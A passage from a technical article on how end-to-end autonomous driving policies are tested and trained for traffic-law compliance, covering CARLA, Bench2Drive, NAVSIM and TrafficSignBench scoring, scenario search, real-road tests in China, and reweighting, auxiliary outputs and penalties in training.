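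These figures are the shares of systems that committed a violation, not rates per kilometre, and the team designed the scenarios to provoke violations. The systems came from research institutions, so the results are weak evidence about commercial products. Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate, which is good evidence that the violations it reported were real. It is less clear whether they also searched the drives for violations the monitor missed.

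Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems treat other road users as physical objects to avoid and don't represent who has priority. This is plausible, particularly because the traffic was virtual. The cars presumably received its position as data, so missed detections are a less likely cause. They also attribute violations in general to learning from data, but the field test can't support that claim because they don't report which of the 20 systems were end-to-end.

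### Whether a car should always obey the letter of the law

Obeying traffic rules strictly can be impractical or unsafe. A car that never crosses a solid line can get stuck behind a stopped van, and one that never passes a red light can block an ambulance. Human drivers handle such cases without a list of exceptions, and defenders of end-to-end learning can argue that a network trained on their driving will learn the same judgement. Jian and colleagues themselves want future systems to apply legal constraints more flexibly, because briefly breaking a rule may be justified in an emergency.

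Exceptions to traffic rules should be explicit so that other people can review them. Tesla's rolling stop was a written exception, so NHTSA could identify exactly what it objected to and Tesla could switch it off. But writing an exception down doesn't make it lawful, and the company that profits from a smoother ride shouldn't be the only one to approve it.

Nobody can list every justified exception in advance, but a monitor can record each departure from the law and the higher-ranked rule that led to it, so that reviewers can later decide whether the departure was justified. Benchmarks such as *ScenicRules* (2026) test driving systems against several ranked or competing objectives. Developers can also use rule scores as training rewards or to reject a planned path.

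Each exception also creates a new way for a perception error to cause a violation. Suppose that in a million stops at red lights, an ambulance needs the car to move across the stop line 20 times, and the car wrongly detects an ambulance 100 other times (these numbers are invented). If the car crosses the line all 120 times, 100 of the crossings are unjustified. Reviewers therefore need to check both the wording of an exception and how reliably the car recognises when it applies.

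## Finding failures in simulation and on test tracks before release

A rule monitor can flag only the violations that occur in the drives it checks. Developers therefore need tests that provoke violations before customers encounter them. Open-loop tests take the least effort, but a policy that runs a red light can still score well on them.

### A good open-loop score at a red light

Suppose a recorded driver is waiting at a red light, one metre before the line, and the policy plans to pull away at 1 m/s². After $t$ seconds, the planned position is $t^2/2$ metres ahead of the recorded one, so the planned path crosses the line after 1.4 seconds. According to *iPad* (2025), the widely used Bench2Drive benchmark defines open-loop error as the average distance between the planned and recorded positions over two seconds, sampled twice a second. The four distances are 0.125, 0.5, 1.125 and 2 metres,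 so the error is 0.94 metres.

Like the training loss, this error does not depend on direction. A policy that brakes 1 m/s² harder than the human when approaching the light also has an error of 0.94 metres, although it stops legally. If 990 other frames have a mean error of 0.50 metres, ten frames in which the policy plans to run the light raise the mean only to 0.504 metres.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of error with closed-loop results for seven driving models in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score in simulation. Hydra-NeXt had the highest score, with an error of 0.92 metres. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, though the figures in their table give about −0.14. With seven models, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

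### The CARLA driving score

In a closed-loop test the car actually crosses the line, and the designers of the test have to decide how much that should cost. On the public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator, the driving score for a route is the percentage completed, $R$, multiplied by a penalty $P$. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the current penalty as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

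where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is the coefficient for that type. Running a red light has a coefficient of 0.40, so a drive that completes the route with one red-light violation scores $100/1.4 \approx 71.4$. The older version, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction.

| One infraction on a completed route | Coefficient (2.1) | Score (2.1) | Factor (2.0) | Score (2.0) |
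|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.00 | 50.0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.70 | 58.8 | 0.60 | 60 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.60 | 62.5 | 0.65 | 65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71.4 | 0.70 | 70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80.0 | 0.80 | 80 |

Both pages also show a sample results file in which a car that ran one red light has a penalty of 0.8. This value matches neither formula and appears to be a leftover.

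The two versions differ mainly when violations accumulate. Suppose a car has driven half the route without a fault and will run two red lights if it continues. Under the old formula, it scores higher by stopping there (50) than by finishing ($100 \times 0.7^2 = 49$). Under the new one, finishing scores 55.6. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), CARLA changed the formula to encourage policies to complete the route, after the best score under version 2.0 had reached only 6.8 out of 100. The drawback is that each additional violation lowers the score by less. The first red light removes 28.6 points and the fifth removes 5.1.

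Averaging over many routes also hides differences in how policies fail. For example, suppose two policies each drive 100 routes and are scored with the older factors. Both would average 97 if one completed every route but ran a red light on ten of them, while the other obeyed every light but never pulled away on three routes.

Counting each type of violation per kilometre is more informative than using a single traffic-law score. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports these rates for four learned policies in CARLA. Depending on the benchmark, Transfuser ran between 0 and 0.21 red lights per kilometre, while LMDrive's rate reached 2.89. But on one set of long routes, Transfuser ran 1.54 stop signs per kilometre and LMDrive ran none. A single score could rate these two policies about equally, even though an engineer would have to fix different faults in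 each.

The count also depends on how the automatic checker defines a violation. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), researchers inspected 110 red-light violations that CARLA had recorded for their model. In an estimated 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA penalises a car that hasn't fully entered the intersection by then, whereas the formula in the previous section applies only to a car still before the line. The four autopilots' violations were more serious, since most occurred when the light had been red for a while.

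### Traffic law in Bench2Drive, NAVSIM and nuPlan

Bench2Drive runs policies in CARLA on 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one difficult situation. It uses the older penalty factors, so running a red light lowers a route's score by 30%. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) reran eight published models on all the routes. TFv6 did best among those without privileged information about the simulated world, with a driving score of 94.47 and a success rate of 85.91%.

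Success means completing the route without an infraction, so TFv6 failed on 31 routes and lost an average of about 39 points on each. A collision with another vehicle on every failed route would produce roughly that average, as would a red-light violation on 27 of them and a score of zero on the other four.

Bench2Drive also reports success rates for separate skills. For obeying traffic signs and signals, UniAD's rate was 14.21% and VAD's was 19.15%. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) raised these rates to 55.26% and 67.89% by making the models score possible speeds for red lights, stop signs and collisions (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

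Low overall scores on Bench2Drive are hard to interpret because some of the points depend little on the policy. The benchmark's standard controller sometimes replaces a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested a program that uses no sensor data, steers towards those points and drives at a constant 5 m/s. It scored 48.57 even though it could not detect traffic lights, while UniAD scored 53.42 and VAD 52.37. When the researchers stopped the controller from replacing the models' steering, UniAD's score fell to 19.76 and VAD's hardly changed. Only these two of the eight models use that controller, so the problem doesn't affect TFv6's result.

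The comfort score also wrongly favored policies that stop driving. It rates each second separately, and a stationary car passes every limit on acceleration. Across the eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time spent standing still. UniAD and VAD, which stood still nearly half the time, had the highest comfort scores.

NAVSIM tests a driving policy on scenes recorded on real roads. The policy sees one moment and plans four seconds ahead, and a program then simulates a car following the plan. The standard test set has 12,146 scenes, according to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026). The first version's score combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. It has no term for traffic lights, so a plan that runs a red light can get a full score if the car hits nothing and drives smoothly.

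NAVSIM's second version multiplies the score by traffic-light compliance, so a violation reduces the scene's score to zero, a much harsher penalty than Bench2Drive's 30%. *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes the check as whether the car crosses a stop line on red. But the check covers only four seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 40 metres, so it can't catch a policy that would run a light 60 metres ahead. NAVSIM also waives the penalty if the recorded human driver broke the same rule. This avoids penalising policies for map or label errors, but it also leaves them unpenalised when they copy a human violation.

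*DriveZero* (2026) claims the first end-to-end model to beat the human driver on the first version's standard test. That version doesn't check whether the car obeys traffic lights, so the claim doesn't cover them. On a harder set of scenes scored with the second version, the best DriveZero model got 57.1 out of 100, which the paper calls a new record.

nuPlan simulates traffic from recorded drives, but it tests planners that receive the surroundings as data and doesn't render camera images. An end-to-end camera policy therefore can't drive in it. Smirnova and colleagues put it among the benchmarks that mainly report general safety, comfort and progress.

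NAVSIM results predict Bench2Drive results fairly well. For eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the score from NAVSIM's first version and the Bench2Drive driving score. SafeDrive was the main exception, ranking third in NAVSIM and fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because the Bench2Drive protocol they used leaves such penalties out of the driving score. The correlation also isn't evidence about how models handle red lights, because one of the two scores doesn't include them.

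### TrafficSignBench

*TrafficSignBench* tests one rule at a time. It is the source of the earlier finding that standard planners mostly ignore signs they have no data on. Smirnova and colleagues built 29 types of scenario from 34 signs, because some signs share a rule and others only end a restriction. Six types concern priority, such as yielding at a roundabout. Four concern speed, eight concern obstacles and reserved lanes, and 11 concern routing, such as no-entry signs and banned turns. The benchmark doesn't test traffic lights.

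The researchers cut 26,020 pieces out of real maps of Moscow and placed traffic signs on them. They arranged each scene so that a planner couldn't obey the signs by luck. For example, a no-entry sign blocks the shortest route. At a priority sign, the simulator releases a convoy on the main road just as the test car arrives. At a crossing, some pedestrians step out late.

Each sign has 100 maps, 80 for training and 20 for testing. Each map has ten variants with different traffic, starting speeds and route lengths, which gives 5,800 test scenes. The team divided the maps before placing the signs, so a planner can't have trained on a test location.

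For each sign, a program monitors the drive and records any violation. A car that crashes before reaching the sign has not broken the rule, so the main measure counts a drive as successful only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The 17 planners tested were eight standard ones, the same eight with hand-written constraints for the signs, and PlanT-2 after training on lawful drives.

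| Planner | Driving score | Reached destination | Reached it and obeyed the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (hand-written car-following model) | 35.7 | 66.4% | 7.2% |
| Four variants of IDM | 27.1–28.0 | 51.0–52.3% | 8.8–9.0% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 35.6 | 67.9% | 3.2% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 39.6 | 73.7% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation) | 28.6 | 56.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 trained on lawful drives | 74.2 | 74.8% | 72.3% |
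| The eight standard planners with hand-written constraints | 65.3–80.9 | 65.9–81.3% | 64.3–80.0% |

Among the standard planners, CaRL had the highest driving score but the lowest rate of lawful arrivals. It reached the destination in 73.7% of drives, but broke the rule under test in roughly 96% of those.

Strong general scores therefore didn't predict compliance. Across the eight standard planners and the retrained PlanT-2, the rank correlation between driving score and lawful arrivals was −0.20. Without the retrained planner, the figures in the table give about −0.7, so planners with higher driving scores tended to have fewer lawful arrivals. This is weak evidence at best, because five of the eight are versions of one car-following model. Lawful arrivals tracked the collision rate much more closely, with fewer collisions going with more lawful arrivals (correlation −0.93), but this link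 almost disappeared for routing signs.

The relationship between driving scores and compliance could be different for planners that can read signs. Those with hand-written constraints scored high on both, and most of their remaining failures were crashes or missed destinations. At one type of sign, the retrained PlanT-2 obeyed the rule every time but completed only 36% of the drives legally, because it often crashed or left the road.

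### Searching for the conditions that cause a violation

A benchmark with fixed scenes finds only the failures its designers thought of. Scenario search lets a program look for others:

1. Choose which features of a scene may vary, such as the height of the sun or the behaviour of the car ahead.
2. Let the policy drive the scene in simulation.
3. Compute how far the drive was from a violation, for example with the robustness score.
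4. Change the features that reduced this margin, and run the scene again.
5. When the margin becomes negative, save the case and group it with others that have the same cause.

A car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 50 metres from the stop line when the light turns yellow for three seconds. At that speed it can't reach the line before the light turns red, so it has to stop. The policy brakes at 4 m/s², which takes 28 metres, but how soon it starts braking depends on the conditions. The delays in this example are invented.

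| Run | Sun | Car ahead | Delay before braking | Final distance before the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | 0.5 s | 14.4 m |
| 2 | High | Crosses on yellow | 0.8 s | 9.9 m |
| 3 | Low | None | 1.0 s | 6.9 m |
| 4 | Low | Crosses on yellow | 1.6 s | −2.1 m |

Runs 2 and 3 both reduce the margin, so the program combines their conditions and finds the violation. Pass-or-fail scoring would have recorded three passes and given no basis for choosing the next test.

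Scenes have dozens of features, so the program can't try every combination. Many tools use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the scenes with the smallest margins, mixes their features and adds random changes. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes how AV-Fuzzer first uses such an algorithm to find risky scenes and then searches more closely around them. AutoFuzz trains a neural network during the search to predict which scenes are likely to produce new kinds of violation.

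*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022), an early tool for finding traffic law violations, tested Baidu's Apollo, a modular system, against 24 Chinese traffic laws written in a version of signal temporal logic. It searched separately for violations of each part of a formula to find different ways of breaking the same law. Apollo violated 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the generated test cases caused accidents.

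In one case Apollo had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed the intersection on red. In another it had enough room to stop on yellow but rushed through and crashed. Apollo is a system with written rules, but scenario search is useful for any architecture because it needs only the driving system's behaviour.

However, some of the recorded violations may not be illegal. The law that Sun and colleagues use as their example, as translated, allows cars to pass on green but doesn't oblige them to, while their formula requires a car to start moving within two time steps if its way is clear. The formula is still useful for finding cars that stop driving for no reason.

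*Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the search to end-to-end policies, including TFv6 and SimLingo. The tester specifies an event, such as another car cutting in front, and the method is designed to produce that event and make the policy fail. It measures how often the intended event occurs and sorts the policy's failures into five categories. Measuring how often the event occurs matters because, if the other car follows a fixed path, a policy that drives slightly slower may never meet the cut-in, and the test would count this as good driving.

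*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested the older end-to-end models UniAD and VAD in generated street scenes. Without hostile traffic, both scored above 0.8 out of 1 on two measures, one of them apparently route completion. Their performance dropped notably when vehicles that behaved adversarially were added.

The search may have caused such a drop by creating a situation that nobody could handle, so the drop alone doesn't show that a policy drives badly. If a car cuts in ten metres ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower, a driver who brakes immediately at 6 m/s² needs 8.3 metres to avoid it, but one who takes a second to react will hit it. Similarly, a search that can choose when a traffic light changes may change it when the car is in the dilemma zone, where it can neither cross in time nor stop comfortably. Developers should therefore rerun each failure with a competent reference driver and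 set aside those that the reference driver can't avoid either.

Grouping the failures is harder than finding them, because a hundred violations may share one cause. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a known failure, such as a red-light violation, and generates variations that should have the same cause. It then sorts each new run by whether the scene was invalid, the car drove correctly, or the car failed in a different way. If the failure persists when the rain and traffic change but disappears when the traffic light moves to the other side of the road, engineers can start by checking how the system responds to the light's position.

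In industry, the available tools may be the obstacle. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found AutoFuzz promising, but many of their scenarios came from recorded drives that they couldn't freely search or change. Even a perfect search can't be used to estimate how often cars will fail on the road, because the program chooses runs to provoke failures. If 300 of 10,000 runs end in a violation, the failure rate on real approaches need not be 3%.

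### Replaying real roads in simulation

CARLA's streets are computer graphics, so a policy may fail there only because the images look unfamiliar. Newer simulators reconstruct scenes from real recordings and render what the cameras would see if the car left the recorded path. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests a version of comma.ai's openpilot in three such simulators, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, alongside the model that comma.ai ships. It collects simulated drives only in AlpaSim, so the other two help check whether the model merely adapted to one simulator. Testing in several simulators is especially sensible for openpilot because comma.ai trains it inside a learned simulator, and a test in that same simulator could miss the simulator's errors.

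A test can still differ from real use of the product. The released openpilot model doesn't take a route as input, so the testers gave it the benchmark's navigation commands as turn requests. In the AlpaSim tests, as in *DriveE2E*, other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car. HUGSIM lets the policy drive, but its main score rates the planned path instead of the path the car took, according to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues. A policy could therefore get credit for a plan that the car didn't follow. The best average HUGSIM score reported in *DriveZero* is 46.6.

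There is little evidence that failures in simulation predict failures on real roads. Most of the comparisons above are between simulated tests. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failure rates fell together as a model received more data and computing power. This held within one family of models but not across different architectures, so it gives some support for comparing successive versions of the same policy, but little for ranking different companies' systems.

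Developers could test a simulator directly by reconstructing the intersection in Joppa, running the software version that failed there, and checking whether it fails under the same conditions and drives correctly where the real car did. They need to check both, because a simulator that reproduces most real failures can still produce many more false ones. Suppose one real approach in 1,000 ends in a violation, and the simulator reproduces 80% of those but also produces a false violation in 2% of the others (invented figures). In 100,000 approaches it would produce 80 real failures and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4% of the simulated failures would be genuine. Repeating them on a test track would show which ones to fix.

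### The Dongchedi tests

In July 2025 Dongchedi, ByteDance's car platform, published a test of driver assistance with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that testers put 36 production cars through 15 typical accident situations on real highways and urban roads, using mannequins and mock vehicles. Six were on a highway that Dongchedi had closed for several days.

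No car passed all six highway tests. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) reports that a Tesla Model 3 and a Model X, both from 2023, passed five each, while Xiaomi's SU7 Ultra passed one. The Model 3 failed to deal with a wild boar and the Model X with a construction zone, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China’s Toughest Test Yet*. Other leading cars, including the XPeng G6 and BYD's Z9GT, passed three. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reports that Tesla again did fairly well in the separate urban test but had problems.

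The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) gives a figure of 216 crashes, which can't be right. If all 36 cars had attempted each of the six situations once, there would have been 216 runs in total, and the two Teslas passed ten runs between them. ChinaEVHome reports 183 highway tests, so some cars evidently skipped some situations.

Judging by these counts, each car probably drove each situation about once, which is too few runs for a precise ranking. A car with a 60% chance of passing each test would pass at least five of six about 23% of the time, and a car with an 80% chance would pass three or fewer about 10% of the time. Both Teslas passed five, which is better evidence than either result alone, but the difference between three passes and two means little.

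Critics objected that Dongchedi hadn't controlled the conditions well enough, and alleged that people had interfered with some tests or blocked sensors, iChongqing reports. Dongchedi replied that the results apply only to the situations tested and don't represent a system's overall ability. It also said that people had misused its videos to spread false claims, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*. The objection about conditions is serious, because a test changes if the mock vehicle appears half a second later. Publishing the speeds, distances and vehicle logs for each run would let others check the conditions and the allegations of interference.

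iChongqing reported that Huawei's group of car brands acknowledged the test but declined to comment. Musk said that Tesla had achieved the top results without local training data, and that it was adding data from its simulator and test tracks to pass all six tests. If Tesla trains on these situations, passing later will show only that its system can handle them. Dongchedi would need new situations to measure how the system handles the unexpected.

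The tests don't show whether end-to-end systems are safer than modular ones, because they compared whole cars that differed in sensors, brakes and software. They also mainly tested accident avoidance, so a car could pass without ever having to obey a traffic light.

### Testing whether a warning comes in time

Open-loop replay is a good way to test alerts, although it is a poor test of driving. An alert doesn't move the car, so the recorded frames remain valid until the driver responds. Developers can replay recordings of fog and glare and measure how long the degradation detector takes to issue an alert. Replay can't show how the driver would respond, or whether a policy that drives differently from the recorded human would leave the driver less time to respond.

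Closed-loop benchmarks could measure this warning time but generally don't. CARLA's list of infractions doesn't cover warnings, so a policy that alerts the driver five seconds before running a red light gets the same score of 71.4 as one that gives no alert. The simulated cars in *TrafficSignBench* have no human supervisor to warn.

Scenario search could look for late warnings directly if developers replaced the distance from a violation with a warning margin:

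$$m = t_{\text{available}} - t_{\text{needed}}$$

At 65 mph, a driver with the average response time in the literature needs 5.1 seconds to stop for a stationary obstacle. If the car alerts the driver three seconds before impact, the margin between the time available and the time needed is −2.1 seconds. If it gives no alert, the margin is −5.1 seconds. Testers can then search for the fog, speed and traffic that make the margin smallest. *LawBreaker*'s language already has a variable for the moment when control passes to a human, so testers could write a rule about how early this must happen, although the result would depend on the response time they assume.

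A physical test includes the real chime, display and brakes. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* reports on a programme that also rates how well a car informs its driver. Euro NCAP wrote in the headline that Tesla and Volvo "could do better". Tesla's good results in China are consistent with this, because a car can avoid most obstacles and still warn its driver badly about the rest.

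Even track tests can't easily measure how an ordinary driver would respond. According to InsideEVs, the test drivers in China seem to have supervised throughout with both hands on the wheel. Like participants in takeover experiments, they presumably knew that something was about to happen.

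## Correcting the policy in training and checking it while it drives

When a test exposes a violation, developers can retrain the policy so it makes the mistake less often. They can also add a runtime guard, a separate component that can block or replace the policy's output while the car drives. Retraining usually leaves some failures, and a guard stops only the ones it detects, so developers have good reason to use both. Either can also make the car stop unnecessarily.

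### Changing what the policy imitates

The simplest correction is to change the training data. A fleet operator can search its recordings for situations like the one that went wrong and train on more of them. Recordings of takeovers are useful because drivers often take control when they disagree with what the system is doing. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), an expert supervises a vision-language-action model and takes over when necessary. The model then trains on the takeovers and the moments before them, and learns by trial and error in reconstructions of the same scenes.

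A surprised driver who takes over may brake late or swerve too far, so takeovers aren't perfect examples to copy. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) compared ways of learning from them, using closed-loop tests with five kinds of difficult scenario. A policy that imitated the takeovers succeeded in 75.30% of the tests. A policy trained on a learned scorer's ratings succeeded in 77.34% overall, but in only 36.73% of tests in the kind of scenario it handled worst. The paper's own method beat both. In one scenario with a pedestrian in the road, the original policy braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained policy braked earlier, reached about 3.8 m/s² and nearly stopped. The success rates don't measure how often the car broke a traffic rule.

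Developers can also give more weight in training to rare events already in their data. Sudhakar and colleagues did this in *RedLight-VLA* using only the path the human drove. Their software flags a frame if the next five seconds contain half a second of braking above 1.5 m/s², any braking above 3 m/s², or a drop in speed of more than 30%. It also flags starts from a standstill and strong acceleration. Rarer events get larger weights, up to 15.

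Larger weights would also increase the total loss, which has much the same effect as taking bigger training steps. The software therefore rescales the weights so that they average 1. If 98 frames have a weight of 1 and two have a weight of 15, the average is 1.28. After rescaling, the ordinary frames have a weight of 0.78 and the rare ones 11.7. The rare frames' share of the total weight is 23%, up from 2% without weighting.

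These triggers can't distinguish legal driving from illegal driving. A driver who slows from 15 to 2 m/s and then rolls through a stop sign has slowed by far more than 30%, so the violation gets extra weight. It makes sense to remove illegal demonstrations before weighting the data, and a rule monitor can find many of them.

Even a good filter may leave enough rolling stops in the training data to affect the policy. In the earlier stop-sign example, 70 of 100 drivers rolled through at 2 m/s and 30 stopped. Suppose a monitor removes 95% of the rolling stops and wrongly discards 2% of the legal ones (invented figures). That leaves 3.5 rolling stops and 29.4 legal ones, so 11% of the remaining drivers roll through. A policy that minimises squared error would still pass the sign at about 0.2 m/s.

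Filtering can also remove too much. If people mostly roll through stop signs on empty streets, deleting those drives leaves few examples of empty streets. Developers could instead keep those drives and correct the recorded speed so that the car stops at the line, but the later camera frames would no longer match the corrected drive. This is one reason to generate lawful drives in simulation, as Smirnova and colleagues did.

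### Making the network report the traffic light

The second part of *RedLight-VLA* trains the network to predict the state of the traffic light. Sudhakar and colleagues added three blank slots to the sequence that the language model processes, one for the light and two for the stop line. After the model combines the images with the car's motion and route, small additional networks use the slots to predict whether a light applies to the car, whether it is red or green, and where the stop line is. The training labels come from existing perception software, so nobody has to label the images by hand, but the network also learns the software's mistakes.

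The team compared four versions of the model with the same network and training data:

| Training | Plans that cross the line on red | False stops at green | Speed error at the line | Average path error near lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s | 0.274 m |
| Reweighting only | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.264 m |
| Extra outputs only | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s | 0.255 m |
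| Both | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s | 0.247 m |

The extra outputs alone achieved the whole reduction in red-light overshoots. Adding reweighting brought the speed at the stop line closer to the human driver's. The full method avoids five overshoots per 1,000 eligible red-light cases and adds seven false stops per 1,000 eligible green-light cases.

Much of the improvement also seems unrelated to traffic lights, since the average path error fell by 9.9% near lights and by 10.1% elsewhere. The team could test whether the planned path depends on the reported light by changing that slot from "red" to "green" while keeping the image the same. If the path stayed the same, the extra output would describe the light but have little effect on the path. All of these results are from offline tests on recordings of real drives.

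### Training on the policy's own mistakes

A policy that trains only on human drives gets little practice at recovering from its own errors, which can compound. Goff and colleagues at comma.ai addressed this by letting the policy drive in a simulator and teaching it how to recover. Their learned simulator, or world model, is a network that generates the next camera image from the previous images and the car's movement. Training works like this:

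1. The simulator starts from two seconds of a real drive and also receives a later part of the same drive.
2. The policy chooses how sharply to turn and how much to accelerate.
3. A model of the vehicle works out how the car moves, including effects such as delayed steering and wind.
4. The world model generates the image the camera would see from the new position.
5. A planner that knows the later part of the drive predicts how a human would get there from the car's current position.
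6. The policy trains to match the planner's actions.

The planner is a useful teacher because it has access to the human's future drive. If the policy drifts half a metre to the left, the planner's path must still end where the human ended up, so it leads the car back. This resembles DAgger, with a network in place of the human expert.

The team compared this with training on recordings alone and with an older kind of simulator that shifts real images using a depth map. They tested all three policies in a separate simulator, MetaDrive:

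| Test | Recorded drives only | Shifted real images | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Path error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest error on recordings was by far the worst at driving, which is strong evidence for training a policy on its own mistakes. The learned world model did no better than shifted images in these tests. It should do better than them for braking, because shifted images usually become unreliable more than four metres from the recorded position. If a car is travelling at 15 m/s and the policy starts braking at 3 m/s² one second later than the human did, the car is 4.5 metres ahead of the recording two seconds after the human started braking.

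A policy can also learn new shortcuts from a simulator. Visual flaws in the shifted images revealed how far the car had moved from the recorded path, and the policy used them to predict the correction. The researchers countered this by adding noise that limited the image network's output to about 700 bits of information.

They also tested both simulator-trained policies on real roads, with 500 openpilot users who made about 87,000 trips over about two months. Users had the system engaged for 48% of the distance with the policy trained on shifted images and 52% with the one trained in the world model. This shows that people found the policies useful enough to leave on, but it doesn't measure safety, because the published figures don't include crashes or dangerous interventions.

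The experiment also covered only steering. A classical cruise control managed the speed, and none of the tests involved a traffic light. Extending the method to red lights could be difficult because the world model works with images of only 128 by 256 pixels. Assuming the camera covers 60 degrees, a lamp 30 centimetres wide appears about one pixel wide from 60 metres away. In one published example, the world model turned the traffic light green to match the later part of the recorded drive. This makes the video consistent, but such a change in a simulator could hide a violation.

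The main alternative, reinforcement learning, lets a policy discover behaviour that no teacher demonstrated. According to *OPTED* (2026), it typically needs orders of magnitude more interaction than supervised learning, and each step requires computationally intensive image rendering. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) nevertheless uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune an end-to-end policy inside a learned simulator. *DriveZero* first trains a teacher without rendering, by giving it objects, maps and traffic lights as data. The teacher trained in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once and finished in about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. A camera-based policy then learned to copy its paths.

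### Choosing the size of a penalty

Neither a human-like teacher nor practice in a simulator guarantees lawful driving. Developers can add the law to the objective directly:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(o), a)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi_\theta(o))\big]$$

The first term, the imitation loss, measures how far the policy's output for input $o$ is from the human's action $a$. In the second term, $V$ is 1 if the planned path breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for a violation.

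Suppose the policy can only stop or go at a traffic light, the recorded drivers always obey the light, and doing the opposite of what they did costs 1. If the light is red with probability $p$, given what the camera sees, going has an expected cost of $p(1+\lambda)$ and stopping has an expected cost of $1-p$. The policy should stop if

$$p > \frac{1}{2+\lambda}$$

Now take 1,000 invented approaches. In 400, the light is red with 99% probability. In 40, glare makes it uncertain, with a 25% chance of red. Another 60 have a 5% chance of red, and the remaining 500 have a 0.2% chance. The expected results are:

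| Penalty $\lambda$ | The car stops if the chance of red is above | Red lights run | Needless stops at green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14 | 4 |
| 1 | 33% | 14 | 4 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4 | 34 |
| 30 | 3.1% | 1 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 590 |

A penalty of 1 for running a red light is too small to alter any decision. A penalty of 1,000 eliminates red-light violations by making the car stop at every light, even green ones. The penalty only determines how the policy acts under uncertainty. To reduce both kinds of error, developers have to improve perception, for example so that the camera can detect the light's color through glare.

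*DriveZero* reports a trade-off of this kind in closed-loop simulation with nuPlan. Adding a red-light penalty reduced the teacher's violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%, counting only scenes where the human had obeyed the light. All six of its nuPlan scores fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Those scores don't account for traffic lights, so they reflect the drawbacks of more cautious driving but not the benefit of fewer violations. Some of the drop may also be noise, since two runs without the penalty, apparently with the same settings, differ by 3.5 points on one of the tests. The teacher used for *DriveZero*'s record results had no red-light penalty.

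*MindDrive* (2025) found that a penalty can also affect unrelated manoeuvres. It trained a vision-language-action model by trial and error, with a reward of −1 for running a red light. Compared with imitation alone, results rose by 1.52% for traffic signs and 8.97% for emergency braking, but overtaking got noticeably worse. The paper attributes this to conflicting reward signals.

*CLEAR* (2026) trains a policy in CARLA, penalising it and ending the drive when it runs a red light or stop sign. The policy also loses any reward it could have earned on the rest of the route, so it loses more for a violation near the start than for one near the end. Early in training, such a severe penalty can teach the policy to avoid violations by not moving. *CORAL* (2026) introduces its red-light penalty gradually, from the second stage of training. It also rewards the car for stopping correctly and for resuming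 on green, and penalises it for idling. This seems a sensible way to train a policy to obey red lights without then getting stuck.

Some rules are too vague to turn into a simple penalty. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model to score driving, including whether it is legal. Using these scores improved safety but slightly reduced efficiency. However, if the model and the policy both miss a faint red light, training will reward the policy for running it.

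### Fine-tuning with the Highway Code

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026), Dagda, Asodia and colleagues trained a model with about 2 billion parameters to imitate a rule-based driver in CARLA, using roughly 20,000 images. They then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning, using parts of the UK Highway Code as a reward.

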